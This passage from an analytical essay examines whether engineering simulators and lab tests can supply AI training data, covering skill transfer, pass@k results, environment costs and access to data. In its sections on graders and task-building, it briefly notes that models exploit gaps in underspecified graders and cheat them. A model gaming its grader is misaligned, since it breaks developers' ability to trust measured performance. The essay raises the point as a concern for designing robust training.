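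Premise 4 therefore gets some support, because better models can learn from problems that earlier ones could not solve. Bailey's theorem-proving runs, in which training did change the parameters, also levelled off on a fixed set of goals. Neither study tests a model that trains for years on a stream of new open problems, which the strong conclusion requires.

### Problems that someone needs solved

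The claim that engineering problems never run out is most convincing when it is about demand for engineering. Solving one problem tends to create others, and it is hard to imagine this process ending. A lighter bracket lets a designer use a thinner wall, which may then vibrate. A hotter engine needs better cooling, and the cooling system needs room and power. When a design is good, rivals copy it and customers start to expect it, so it becomes the minimum.

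Training problems don't have to be useful to anyone. Zeng's model learned from sorting lists, which a computer does perfectly without it. Real needs can still give the training a direction, as the unproved theorems did for Bailey's problem-writer. A few thousand real engineering needs could do the same, with a model writing simpler practice problems around each one it can't yet solve. This is probably the best version of premise 4, because it requires only a modest flow of real needs, and easily generated variants supply the rest of the training problems.

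Training on engineering problems works only if the problems can be graded, and a need doesn't come with a grader. Someone who wants a quieter engine hasn't said how loud it may be, at what speed, or where to measure the noise. To turn that request into a score, an engineer has to choose load cases, limits and tolerances, and a model will exploit whatever the engineer leaves out. In Tandem's experience, the starting files, reference solution and instructions are easy to prepare, and writing the grader is the hardest part of making a task. Each new kind of task needs its own grader.

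## Whether skill learned on engineering problems carries over

Any plan to replace text with engineering feedback depends on Premise 5, that practice at engineering improves a model at other kinds of work, or at least across engineering as a whole. If each new kind of task needs its own grader, the number of graders developers must build depends on how well skill at one task transfers to others.

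Researchers call improvement on untrained kinds of task transfer. It helps to separate three distances:

- **Near transfer** is improvement on another bracket, with a new load, material or outline.
- **Middle transfer** is improvement in another field of engineering, such as circuits or cooling systems after practice on brackets.
- **Far transfer** is improvement outside engineering, in law, medicine or conversation.

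Near transfer is enough to make engineering feedback useful. A company that wants one model for all its engineering work needs either middle transfer or many training environments. Engineering feedback can replace text as training data only if there is far transfer.

### The sceptical view and its opposite

Martín Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, claimed in June 2026 that RL does not generalise. This is plausible because RL trains a model to raise its score, and the score for a bracket design does not measure skill in contract law.

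The opposite view is that planning, checking and tool use are general skills. A model that learns to split an engineering job into parts, test each part and reread the requirements before submitting could do the same with a legal brief, since the same parameters produce both. Engineering would then be good practice for these skills, because its tools detect careless work.

The best-controlled evidence on near transfer comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, in which Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside polygons. The six problem types included ones with gravity, a rotating box or several objects, and a physics engine supplied the correct positions. The model trained on 1,000 problems of each type, all from the easiest level.

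| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Easiest level, as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| Two trained types combined, such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70% |
| A new kind of motion, such as a path that repeats exactly | Near 0 |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined problems, so Casado's claim is false if he meant it literally. The results are consistent with a weaker version, since the skill carried over to harder versions and mixtures of what the model had practised, but not to problems that needed a new idea. Zhang's group found a similar limit in BesiegeField, where the trained model moved supports around but rarely came up with a different mechanism.

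Sun and colleagues suspect that code combines unusually well because a programmer can merge two working modules. They note that an earlier study of mathematics found that skills learned separately transferred weakly to problems that combined them. Physical parts may be closer to mathematics in this respect. A cooling channel cut through a bracket also weakens it, so a designer can't solve for cooling and strength separately and then combine the solutions.

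Li and colleagues tested this more directly in CAD by training ReCAD on one collection of parts, DeepCAD, and testing it on both that collection and another, Fusion 360. When the model worked from written descriptions, its average shape error rose from 72.47 on DeepCAD to 84.89 on Fusion 360, while the error of the best earlier method rose from 98.12 to 142.48. When it worked from pictures, its error nearly tripled, from 29.61 to 80.23, though the earlier method did far worse at 272.06. ReCAD's skill therefore carried over well to a similar collection when it worked from written descriptions.

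ReCAD could also edit, debug and describe CAD models, although its CAD training covered only generating them. Li's group give examples but no scores for these tasks, so the model's failure rate is unknown. The abilities may not come from the CAD training. ReCAD writes its parts as Python programs, and its base model had already learned to edit and debug Python from text. To preserve such abilities, the researchers mixed general conversation and coding examples into the supervised stage, about 28% of the total.

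Evidence is missing on whether skill learned in one field of engineering carries over to another. None of the mechanical or chip-design papers in the earlier sections reports training a model in one field and testing it in another. Grok 4.7's lead on an electrical engineering test isn't evidence of this, since its larger base model could explain the lead.

### Far transfer from software and mathematics

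The strongest evidence for general skills comes from *SWE-RL* (2025), which trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 only to fix bugs in real software projects. It then tested the model on other kinds of tasks and compared it with a version trained on written examples.

| Test (score out of 100) | Before | Written examples | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
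| Using software libraries | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Working out what a program will output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.49 | 85.26 | 86.82 |

The large gain from reinforcement learning (RL) was in reasoning about code, which is close to the training task, and supervised training on written examples produced almost as much improvement there. RL raised the mathematics score by 2.8 points. (Under stricter marking the score rose by 10.5, but most of that came from putting the answer in the requested format.) The closest thing here to a test of far transfer is MMLU, a general-knowledge test that includes questions on law and medicine. RL raised that score by a third of a point, whereas supervised training lowered it.

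A bigger problem for the engineering argument is that no program ran during training in this study. The reward measured how closely the model's repair matched the text of the human programmer's repair. The model learned from records of past engineering, so although this study found the widest transfer of any of these experiments, it is weak evidence about feedback from tools.

Training on mathematics gives mixed results too. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that, among more than 20 reasoning models that were good at mathematics, some had improved in other subjects while others had got worse. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that RL on mathematics disturbed other skills less than supervised training did but produced limited gains outside mathematics.

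Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with the same reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse, so the training problems alone did not determine what carried over. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen3's training improved its coding but did not improve its performance on all tasks.

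Their explanation is that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that RL mostly changes which strategies it picks. In a simplified version of this model, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task after training is

P(after) = P₀(S ∩ M) / P₀(S)

- P₀ is the probability before training.
- S is the set of strategies that the training problems favour most, given how closely those problems resemble the new task.
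- M is the set of strategies that work on the new task.
- S ∩ M is the set of strategies that belong to both.

Suppose a model facing a new task would calculate 40% of the time, try options and check each one 20% of the time, recall a similar case 30% of the time, and guess 10% of the time. Bracket training favours calculating and checking. Suppose it removes the other two methods entirely and leaves the ratio of calculating to checking unchanged. If only checking works on the new task, the model's chance of choosing it rises from 20% to 20/60, or 33%. If the task is a legal question where only recalling a similar case works, the chance of choosing that method falls from 30% to zero. Real training doesn't remove methods entirely, but the formula shows how one reward can help on some untrained tasks and hurt on others.

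A more exact version of the general-skills view is that engineering practice should help with work that rewards the same strategies. Checking against a measurable requirement, for example, is probably more useful in accounting than in conversation. Nobody has measured how much of the work people want from models rewards these strategies.

Large current models are hard to use as evidence of whether engineering skill carries over. In *EdgeBench*, all five models used feedback to improve their work on finance, education, healthcare and law tasks, as they did on software tasks. But the feedback changed only the work in progress, and the developers haven't described the models' training well enough to show whether practice on engineering problems contributed to the improvement in other fields.

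### New abilities or old ones brought out

Transfer also depends on whether RL builds new abilities or only makes a model use what it learned from text more reliably. Enough engineering practice might eventually supply what text no longer does, but only in the first case.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, proposed using pass@k, the CAD buyers' measure of success within k tries, to tell the two apart. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k for a large k measures which problems it can solve at all.

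One study compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with RL did better with one try, but the models without it caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL was about 9% ahead at 128 tries. In a separate RL run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell steadily.

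RL can raise a model's success rate with one try while lowering it with many. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. With 256 tries, it has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ = 99.4% chance of solving each one. If RL then raises its success rate per try to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average success rises from 2% to 30% with one try but falls from 99.4% to 50% with 256 tries.

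To check for lucky guesses among the 256 tries, Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest questions it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the questions. The trained model still fell behind when they made its output as random as the untrained model's. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the models they started from. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's written solutions did raise success at every number of tries.

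Later work has found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised its score by 2.1 points when it had one try per problem but lowered it by 3.4 points when it had 64. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that the questions models could no longer solve after RL outnumbered those they had newly learned to solve. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 problems right only after RL, but the original model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each.

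Whether a model's first answer or its best of many matters more depends on the work. An engineer with a fast simulator can let a model try 256 brackets and keep one that passes, so training may not be worthwhile if it leaves the model able to solve fewer problems in that many tries. A lawyer has no tool to pick a sound brief out of 256, so the first one needs to be good. Training that brings out abilities a model already has is therefore very useful, though it won't make up for the shortage of text.

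### What the replies have settled

The main early reply to Yue's group was that it had studied models with too little training, on subjects those models already knew well. Mingjie Liu and co-authors reported in 2025 that much longer RL expanded what a model could solve on puzzles it had started out poor at. Sun's group then took puzzles from an old computer game about sorting robots and invented a programming language for the solutions, so that no model could have already read any. In one family of puzzles, their starting model solved nothing in 128 tries, but after RL it solved 100% of the test puzzles in that family.

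Ordinary pass/fail training had failed on the same family because every attempt scored zero. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests that each program passed, then switched to pass/fail. The model passed less than 1% of the time for about 450 more updates, and then its success rate rose sharply. On a harder family, the same method never raised the success rate above zero. Preparing with easier pattern-matching puzzles led to success, but preparing with number puzzles of about the same difficulty did not. RL can take a model past the limit that Yue's group described when partial credit or closely related practice lets it start learning.

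Several results from 2026 explain why the two sides kept finding different things. Cheng and colleagues saw pass@1024, the rate of success within 1,024 tries, fall on many tasks after RL, especially in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, where their starting model rarely succeeded, RL raised pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0% and success with a single try from 3.8% to 9.9%. They also sorted solutions by strategy and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used one that was absent from 16 answers by the original model. Some of these strategies may not have been new, because a strategy the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

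Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had originally failed 256 times in a row, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The researchers attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A problem that the model solves once in eight tries is almost certain to be solved within 256, so more training on it can't widen the range of problems the model can solve and only makes its answers more alike. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training set, the model's average chance of solving a problem from two hard test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try (pass@1) but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 tries (pass@256).

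Concentrating training on problems the model had not yet solved, and counting failures as negative so that eight failures still affected training, eliminated the fall in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. On three test sets pass@256 stayed level with the original model or slightly above it. On a hard competition exam it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set, so the size of the effect could easily change. But they show that a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove a model learned nothing new, and that the fall is partly a result of how developers choose problems.

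The rest of the disagreement is partly about what counts as a new skill. Suppose a design takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. It will complete the design about once in 4.5 million tries. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed 74% of the time. The model could already do each step before RL, but no realistic number of tries would have produced the whole design. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for roughly this account, in which RL builds new composite skills from sub-tasks the model can already solve. In an experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models learned two functions separately and then learned through RL to apply one to the result of the other. The paper also cites evidence that RL mostly improves how reliably models carry out a solution, and that weak planning creates a "coverage wall" on unfamiliar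 problems.

So engineering feedback could still do better than the mathematics experiments suggest. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that when RL does create abilities, they come from the whole system of search, interaction and new information around it. A mathematics grader returns only a verdict, while a simulator also returns the place where the part broke, which the model may never have read. Yue's group suggested that their models may have lacked this kind of interaction with an environment. It is reasonable to hope for better results from engineering, but none of the engineering experiments has yet compared pass@256 before and after training.

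### How much RL depends on the pretrained model

On both accounts, RL works with what the model learned in pretraining. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters. They used OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish copies saved at many points during training, and gave the copies the same RL on simple arithmetic word problems, with correct rewards.

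RL on arithmetic raised the score of a model copy that had read 34 billion tokens of text by 0.4 points. A copy that had read 3,896 billion tokens started at only 2.5% and gained 79.5 points. Two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, so a model's score before RL does not always show how much pretraining has prepared it to learn. The amount of text needed also depends on the task. RL brought a copy that had read 462 billion tokens to 97.5% on looking up invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic.

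Even random rewards raised the score of one copy of the model by an average of 26.8 points, soon after the next stage of training began on more carefully selected text. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of that gain, and random rewards lowered the scores of some later copies. Random rewards contain no information about arithmetic, so any gains must have come from what the model had already read and from the wording of the problems.

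Other results, including Cursor's experiment with extra pretraining on code, suggest the same. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that a model's pass@k before RL predicts how well it does afterwards. ReCAD's average error was 179.50 with RL alone, 155.67 with supervised training alone, and 72.47 with the full method.

If this dependence holds generally, the text shortage still matters indirectly, because it limits pretraining. Current models have read about almost every branch of engineering, so developers could keep improving them with graded attempts even if pretraining never got any better. But skills that the pretrained model almost never shows would be hard to train this way. If it succeeds once in a million attempts and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, one success takes 10 billion tokens to find. A model with better pretraining that succeeds once in a thousand attempts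 needs 10 million.

Developers can reduce that dependence by giving partial credit, where the tool can measure how close a design came, or by adding a small amount of targeted text. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified the problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of them, ran ordinary RL, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas RL without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

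Needing only a few dozen solutions is encouraging for engineering. The best models have no stronger model to learn from, but experienced engineers could write that many, and a company's old design files may already contain them. The records Musk has promised could therefore be more useful than they seemed, because they could get a model to the point where it can learn to solve a problem from graded attempts.

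Developers can also add successful attempts at engineering problems to the next model's pretraining text, which helps make up for the shortage of text. But the new text would be about engineering, so it would do little for a model's knowledge of medicine unless the general-skills view is much closer to the truth than the third of a point on MMLU suggests.

Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed propose a way to avoid the need for far transfer. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that an agent should keep learning from its own experience after its release, wherever it works. Such a model could learn law by practising it. But it would need feedback on whether its legal work succeeded. An engineering simulator can't supply that feedback, which may take years to arrive and then concern a single case.

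## What becomes scarce instead of text

Even if all five premises are true, data could still limit AI progress, because developers may not be able to produce enough graded attempts. Each attempt uses computer chips to run the model and processors or a test rig to grade the result. Before that, someone has to write the problem and its grader, and the owners of the tools and records have to allow their use. A shortage of any of these could replace the shortage of text as the main limit.

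### The cost of a million attempts

The simulation costs in this section are illustrative and assume a price of $0.04 an hour for one processor core. Suppose a million attempts each need one simulation. If each is a simple stress calculation that takes 2 core-hours, the total is 1,000,000 × 2 × $0.04 = $80,000. If each is a detailed simulation of a whole vehicle that takes 5,000 core-hours, the total is $200 million. A cluster of 100,000 cores would finish the stress calculations in 20 hours and the vehicle simulations in 5.7 years.

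Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, value a model's own work during training at what customers pay for its output, since chips that are busy with training can't serve customers. They expected the average attempt at a task to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) lists a price of $6 per million output tokens, so an attempt of that length costs $3 and a million attempts cost $3 million.

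The model's writing therefore costs about 37 times as much as running the simple stress calculation, while the vehicle simulation costs about 67 times as much as the writing. The two costs are equal when an attempt uses 75 core-hours of simulation ($3 / $0.04). A developer whose simulations use less than that mostly needs chips, like anyone else who does RL. If attempts grow to a million tokens, Toby Ord's guess for long software tasks, the break-even point rises to 150 core-hours.

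The number of attempts matters as much as the price of each one. The small model that Simonds trained on RocketBench needed about 3,000 simulations to outperform the expert. At $200 each, they would cost $600,000, which a rocket company could easily pay. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, which would cost just over $1 billion at the same price. Expensive simulators therefore suit training for one narrow job much better than training for engineering in general. Simulating a million designs in detail would cost $200 million, but simulating only the best 1% would cut that to $2 million.

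### The cost of writing the problems

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build training environments and at AI developers that use them. Several said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. A task sold exclusively to one customer costs four or five times as much.

Many tasks also need a copy of some software for the model to work in. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put the price of a simple website copy at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, and developers reuse it for later models. A structural simulator would be similar,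 since many design problems can use it.

Putting these prices next to the illustrative ones gives the cost of one training problem on which a model makes 64 attempts.

| What the developer pays for | Basis | Cost for one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the problem and grader | Prices that builders reported | $200–2,000, once |
| The model's attempts | 500,000 tokens each at $6 per million | $192 per training run |
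| Simple simulation | 2 core-hours each (assumed) | $5 per training run |
| Detailed simulation | 5,000 core-hours each (assumed) | $12,800 per training run |
| Physical test | One day each (assumed) | 64 days on one rig per training run |

Writing the problem is the largest expense in a single run with a quick simulator, but even a $2,000 problem costs little compared with a detailed simulation.

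At $1,000 each, a million problems would cost $1 billion. Anthropic had discussed spending more than that on RL environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite. They compare that amount with OpenAI's spending on research computing, projected at about $19 billion for 2026. Even though OpenAI is the larger company, computing power clearly costs more than RL environments.

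A developer may spend little on training problems because good ones are hard to get, so the larger expense isn't necessarily the binding constraint. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the quality customers require. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to check that their tasks work, that a model can't cheat the grader, and that the experts haven't had a language model write everything. This suggests that, at least in that market, careful supervision was scarcer than money.

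Software developers can avoid some of this work because programmers have made so many solved problems public, but most of that material is unusable. Kourabi and Patel describe one automated collection, SWE-rebench, that began with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, under 5%. They also believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups solely to make more tasks from their private code. Mechanical engineers have no public archive of comparable size that pairs drawings with tests.

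### The case for expert-built problems

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu run Mechanize, which builds and sells training environments. They argue that developers should pay much more for each task. Their reasoning, at 2025 prices, goes as follows:

1. An attempt of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens costs $7.50.
2. With 64 attempts, one training run costs $480 per task.
3. If the developer uses the task in five runs, the computing comes to $2,400.
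4. Data and computing power are complementary, so a developer who spends too little on one wastes much of the other. Paying $100 for a task that will use up $2,400 of computing is a false economy.

Besiroglu and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. In *Sweatshop data is over*, they add that specialists' unwritten knowledge is now the bottleneck, and that only people who work on an environment full-time for months can build that knowledge into it.

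Buyers' complaints give this some independent support. A researcher at one AI developer told Barber and Denain that many sellers produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

The numbers are less convincing than the principle. At Grok 4.7's price, the same five runs cost $960. On the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one estimate put the cost of computing for a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, and someone replied that this was 10 or 100 times too low. The plausible range is therefore $10 to $100,000, which is too wide to set a price by. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain collected around the start of 2026 were also below the forecast, though the year wasn't over.

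Expert time is probably best spent on new kinds of problem and on graders, rather than on the hand-crafted single tasks that Mechanize recommends and sells. A program like those Zeng and colleagues wrote can generate any number of problems. If an expert spends $20,000 worth of time on a bracket generator that yields a thousand useful problems, each problem costs $20. The expert should then move on to another kind of part.

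Either way, experts are still necessary. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (June 2026) reported that hundreds of subject experts train Grok. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (December 2026) describes a science model that learned by RL on research tasks written by physicists. If specialists' unwritten knowledge really is the bottleneck, models trained on engineering problems still depend on human knowledge, but they get it from problems that someone has to pay people to write instead of from text that people had already published.

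### Feedback from physical experiments

Mathematics shows how fast progress can be when checking takes almost no effort. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro thinking mode, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Software can check a proof, but it can't settle whether an alloy will crack at high temperature. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes the same comparison for biology, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

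If each attempt needs a physical test that takes a day, a million attempts on 100 test rigs would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. With 10,000 rigs they would take 100 days, so for short tests the total time depends mostly on how many rigs a developer can afford.

More rigs don't let training updates run in parallel, because the model has to see the results of one round before it starts the next. Simonds's model needed 50 updates for one rocket task and 84 for the other. With one-day tests, that takes 50 or 84 days however many rigs the developer owns. With six-month durability tests, it takes 25 or 42 years. Developers can reduce the number of updates by learning more from each round, but feedback on a part that has to survive for years will always be slow unless a faster test can replace the full-length one.

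Rocket launches, one of Musk's examples, are among the slowest sources of feedback from reality. SpaceX made five test flights of its Starship rocket in 2025. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would take more than a year and a half. Engineers learn a lot from each flight because they already understand rockets and study thousands of measurements, but a model that received only a pass or a fail would learn almost nothing.

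Automated laboratories are much faster, at least for chemistry and materials. In the A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and a neighbouring national laboratory, robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays, and an AI agent chooses the next experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, says the lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a powder runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, sometimes in the middle of the night, and tries to fix the problem remotely.

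*Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a robotic laboratory that ran 96 small reactions at once to make quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, and heated them for eight hours. A million such reactions would take 10,417 runs, or about nine and a half years on one set of equipment running without pauses. Ten sets would finish in about a year. A well-funded company could realistically collect that much data, but only from experiments that fit into a well a few millimetres across, which excludes tests of jet engines, for example.

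Periodic Labs is the clearest attempt to build a company around this kind of feedback. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind, founded it and raised $300 million in its first round. According to 机器之心, Fedus thinks published data on materials is a poor basis for training. Two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, papers leave out most of the choices that went into making a sample, and researchers rarely publish failures. The company therefore combines a language model and physics simulations with its own laboratory.

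Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* reports that Fedus wrote, when Periodic Labs launched, that each experiment can produce gigabytes of data. At about four bytes per token, Epoch AI's 300 trillion usable tokens come to 1.2 million gigabytes, the same amount of data as 1.2 million experiments producing one gigabyte each. The experimental data would contain less information than the text, because most of a scan records nearly the same background each time. But each experiment's measurements would still contain far more than the one bit in a pass or fail result, so a laboratory with slow experiments has good reason to train on them too.

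A model still can't learn much from a measurement without context. Fedus said that twenty-year-old simulation results are close to useless on their own, because nobody can tell what the researchers were trying to do or whether the result counted as a success. To record that context, Periodic tried having its scientists wear cameras in the laboratory. They didn't like it, so the company switched to voice notes and uploads from their notebooks.

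Periodic needed more measurements, but it also found that even a small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could make sense of. In September 2026 it released Periodic Neon, a model of about a trillion parameters that interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which researchers use to work out how the atoms in a material are arranged. Periodic trained the model on data from its own laboratory, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark Periodic built.

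Grading can also go wrong when experimental results are misinterpreted. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. The robots had run real experiments, but the reported successes depended on how people and software read the results. Training a model with a reward for each reported success would have rewarded the misreadings too.

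### Who can get the records and the tools

Physical engineering has its own data shortage, which is why P-1 AI exists. Paul Eremenko, a former chief technology officer of Airbus, co-founded the company to build an AI engineer called Archie. In Sequoia Capital's *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, he explains that a model would need millions of aircraft designs to predict the effect of enlarging a wing by 10%. People have produced perhaps a thousand designs since the Wright brothers, and no company can see them all.

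P-1 therefore generates hypothetical designs and uses physics to calculate how each would perform. It samples densely around designs that engineers already favour and sparsely at the extremes, because a model can learn even from a terrible design why nobody builds it. At the illustrative prices above, simulating a million aircraft at 5,000 core-hours each would cost $200 million, which helps explain why P-1 began with air conditioners. Its first commercial product is for data-centre cooling systems, which have around a thousand unique parts, compared with about a million in an aircraft. In the 2025 interview, Eremenko said he expected to increase complexity tenfold each year.

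Eremenko said that, at least initially, P-1 has to create a separate data set for each type of product, so he is not counting on skill with cooling systems to carry over to aircraft. He also expects synthetic designs to get Archie only to the level of a newly graduated engineer. For Archie to go further, customers would have to let it learn from their own files, including cost data and records of what went wrong in use.

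SpaceX already owns such files, but its plan for Grok excludes those covered by US arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. ITHome expects this to rule out the core technology of the Merlin and Raptor engines and of rocket guidance systems, but to allow data on manufacturing, materials and Starlink satellite hardware. The rules cover access by foreign nationals, as Basenor notes, so a company could hardly put restricted data into a model available worldwide. Results from new tests of a restricted engine would probably fall under the same rules. The exclusion would then limit engineering feedback as well as records in rocketry, Musk's favourite example.

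There is little sign yet that the plan has reached a released model. Musk announced it in July 2026, and xAI's summary of Grok 4.6's training data covers data collected no later than June, apart from continuing refinements. The September announcement of Grok 4.7 doesn't mention SpaceX's engineering data, and four days later Musk was still describing the data as an opportunity.

SpaceX also wants to train on what its staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that the company has not fully explained which employee data it will use. It hasn't said how it will collect the data or whether staff can refuse, according to The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September*.

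Meta's experience suggests that getting people's permission to record them can be the hard part. In April 2026 Meta began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots to show AI agents how people use computers. About 1,600 employees signed a petition against it. Meta paused the programme in June, after private conversations and performance data became visible across the company. Such recordings can be useful for more than imitation, since according to Tech Brew they also help developers build simulated workplaces where a model can learn by trial and error.

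These recordings would add little to the supply of text. A company with 10,000 employees who each type 5,000 words on each of 250 working days would produce 12.5 billion words a year, or about 16 billion tokens, roughly 0.005% of the 300 trillion tokens. As with Cursor's data, any benefit would have to come from showing how people work.

The search for such material has reached defunct startups. Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026) reports that SpaceX has discussed buying their customer records to train Grok, and notes that in Europe a defunct company can't sell data it never had the right to sell. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a similar worry inside Cursor while SpaceX was buying the company.

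Simulators also have owners, and vendors of commercial engineering software commonly limit how many people or jobs can use a licence at once. Musk's plan to run 10,000 copies of the Cadence and Synopsys programs would therefore depend on those companies' terms, and Synopsys is training its own models. Barber and Denain found that software companies are natural partners for building environments, but that some are hostile. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Vendors have less leverage where free tools are good enough, as the solver CalculiX was for Son and colleagues.

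### Is costly feedback still a shortage of data?

One answer is that engineering feedback leaves developers with the same kind of shortage. They could always pay people to write more text, so running out of data means running out of data at an acceptable price. A company that can't buy enough good engineering problems, or has to wait six months for each test result, is in the same position. Kourabi and Patel note that pretraining could draw on the whole internet, whereas people have to construct most RL tasks from scratch. On this view, the accumulated writing of billions of people was a one-time resource, and engineering offers nothing comparable.

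The other answer is that an expensive source of training data can still grow. Nobody can add to what people wrote before 2020, but a company can buy more chips and test rigs, which may get cheaper. The price of a million output tokens from xAI's main model went from $15 in August 2025 to $6 in September 2026. A simulator that is too expensive for training today may be affordable in a few years, while the wages of people paid to write are unlikely to drop. A grader can also be reused in a way that a page of text can't, because it can score designs that no earlier model could have produced.

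Each answer is right about a different part of engineering. In software, and in design problems that a quick simulator can grade, most of the cost of further feedback comes from running the model. The developer still needs people to write new kinds of problem, but once a grader exists, more chips produce more useful attempts until the model has mastered the problem. In these areas, computing power has arguably replaced data as the limit.

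When grading requires a flight, a long durability test or a patient's recovery, each new result takes nearly as long as the last and often costs as much. A developer who wants a model to learn from a thousand engine failures currently has to find records of that many failures or cause them. Better models may choose more informative experiments, and better simulators may make some experiments unnecessary.
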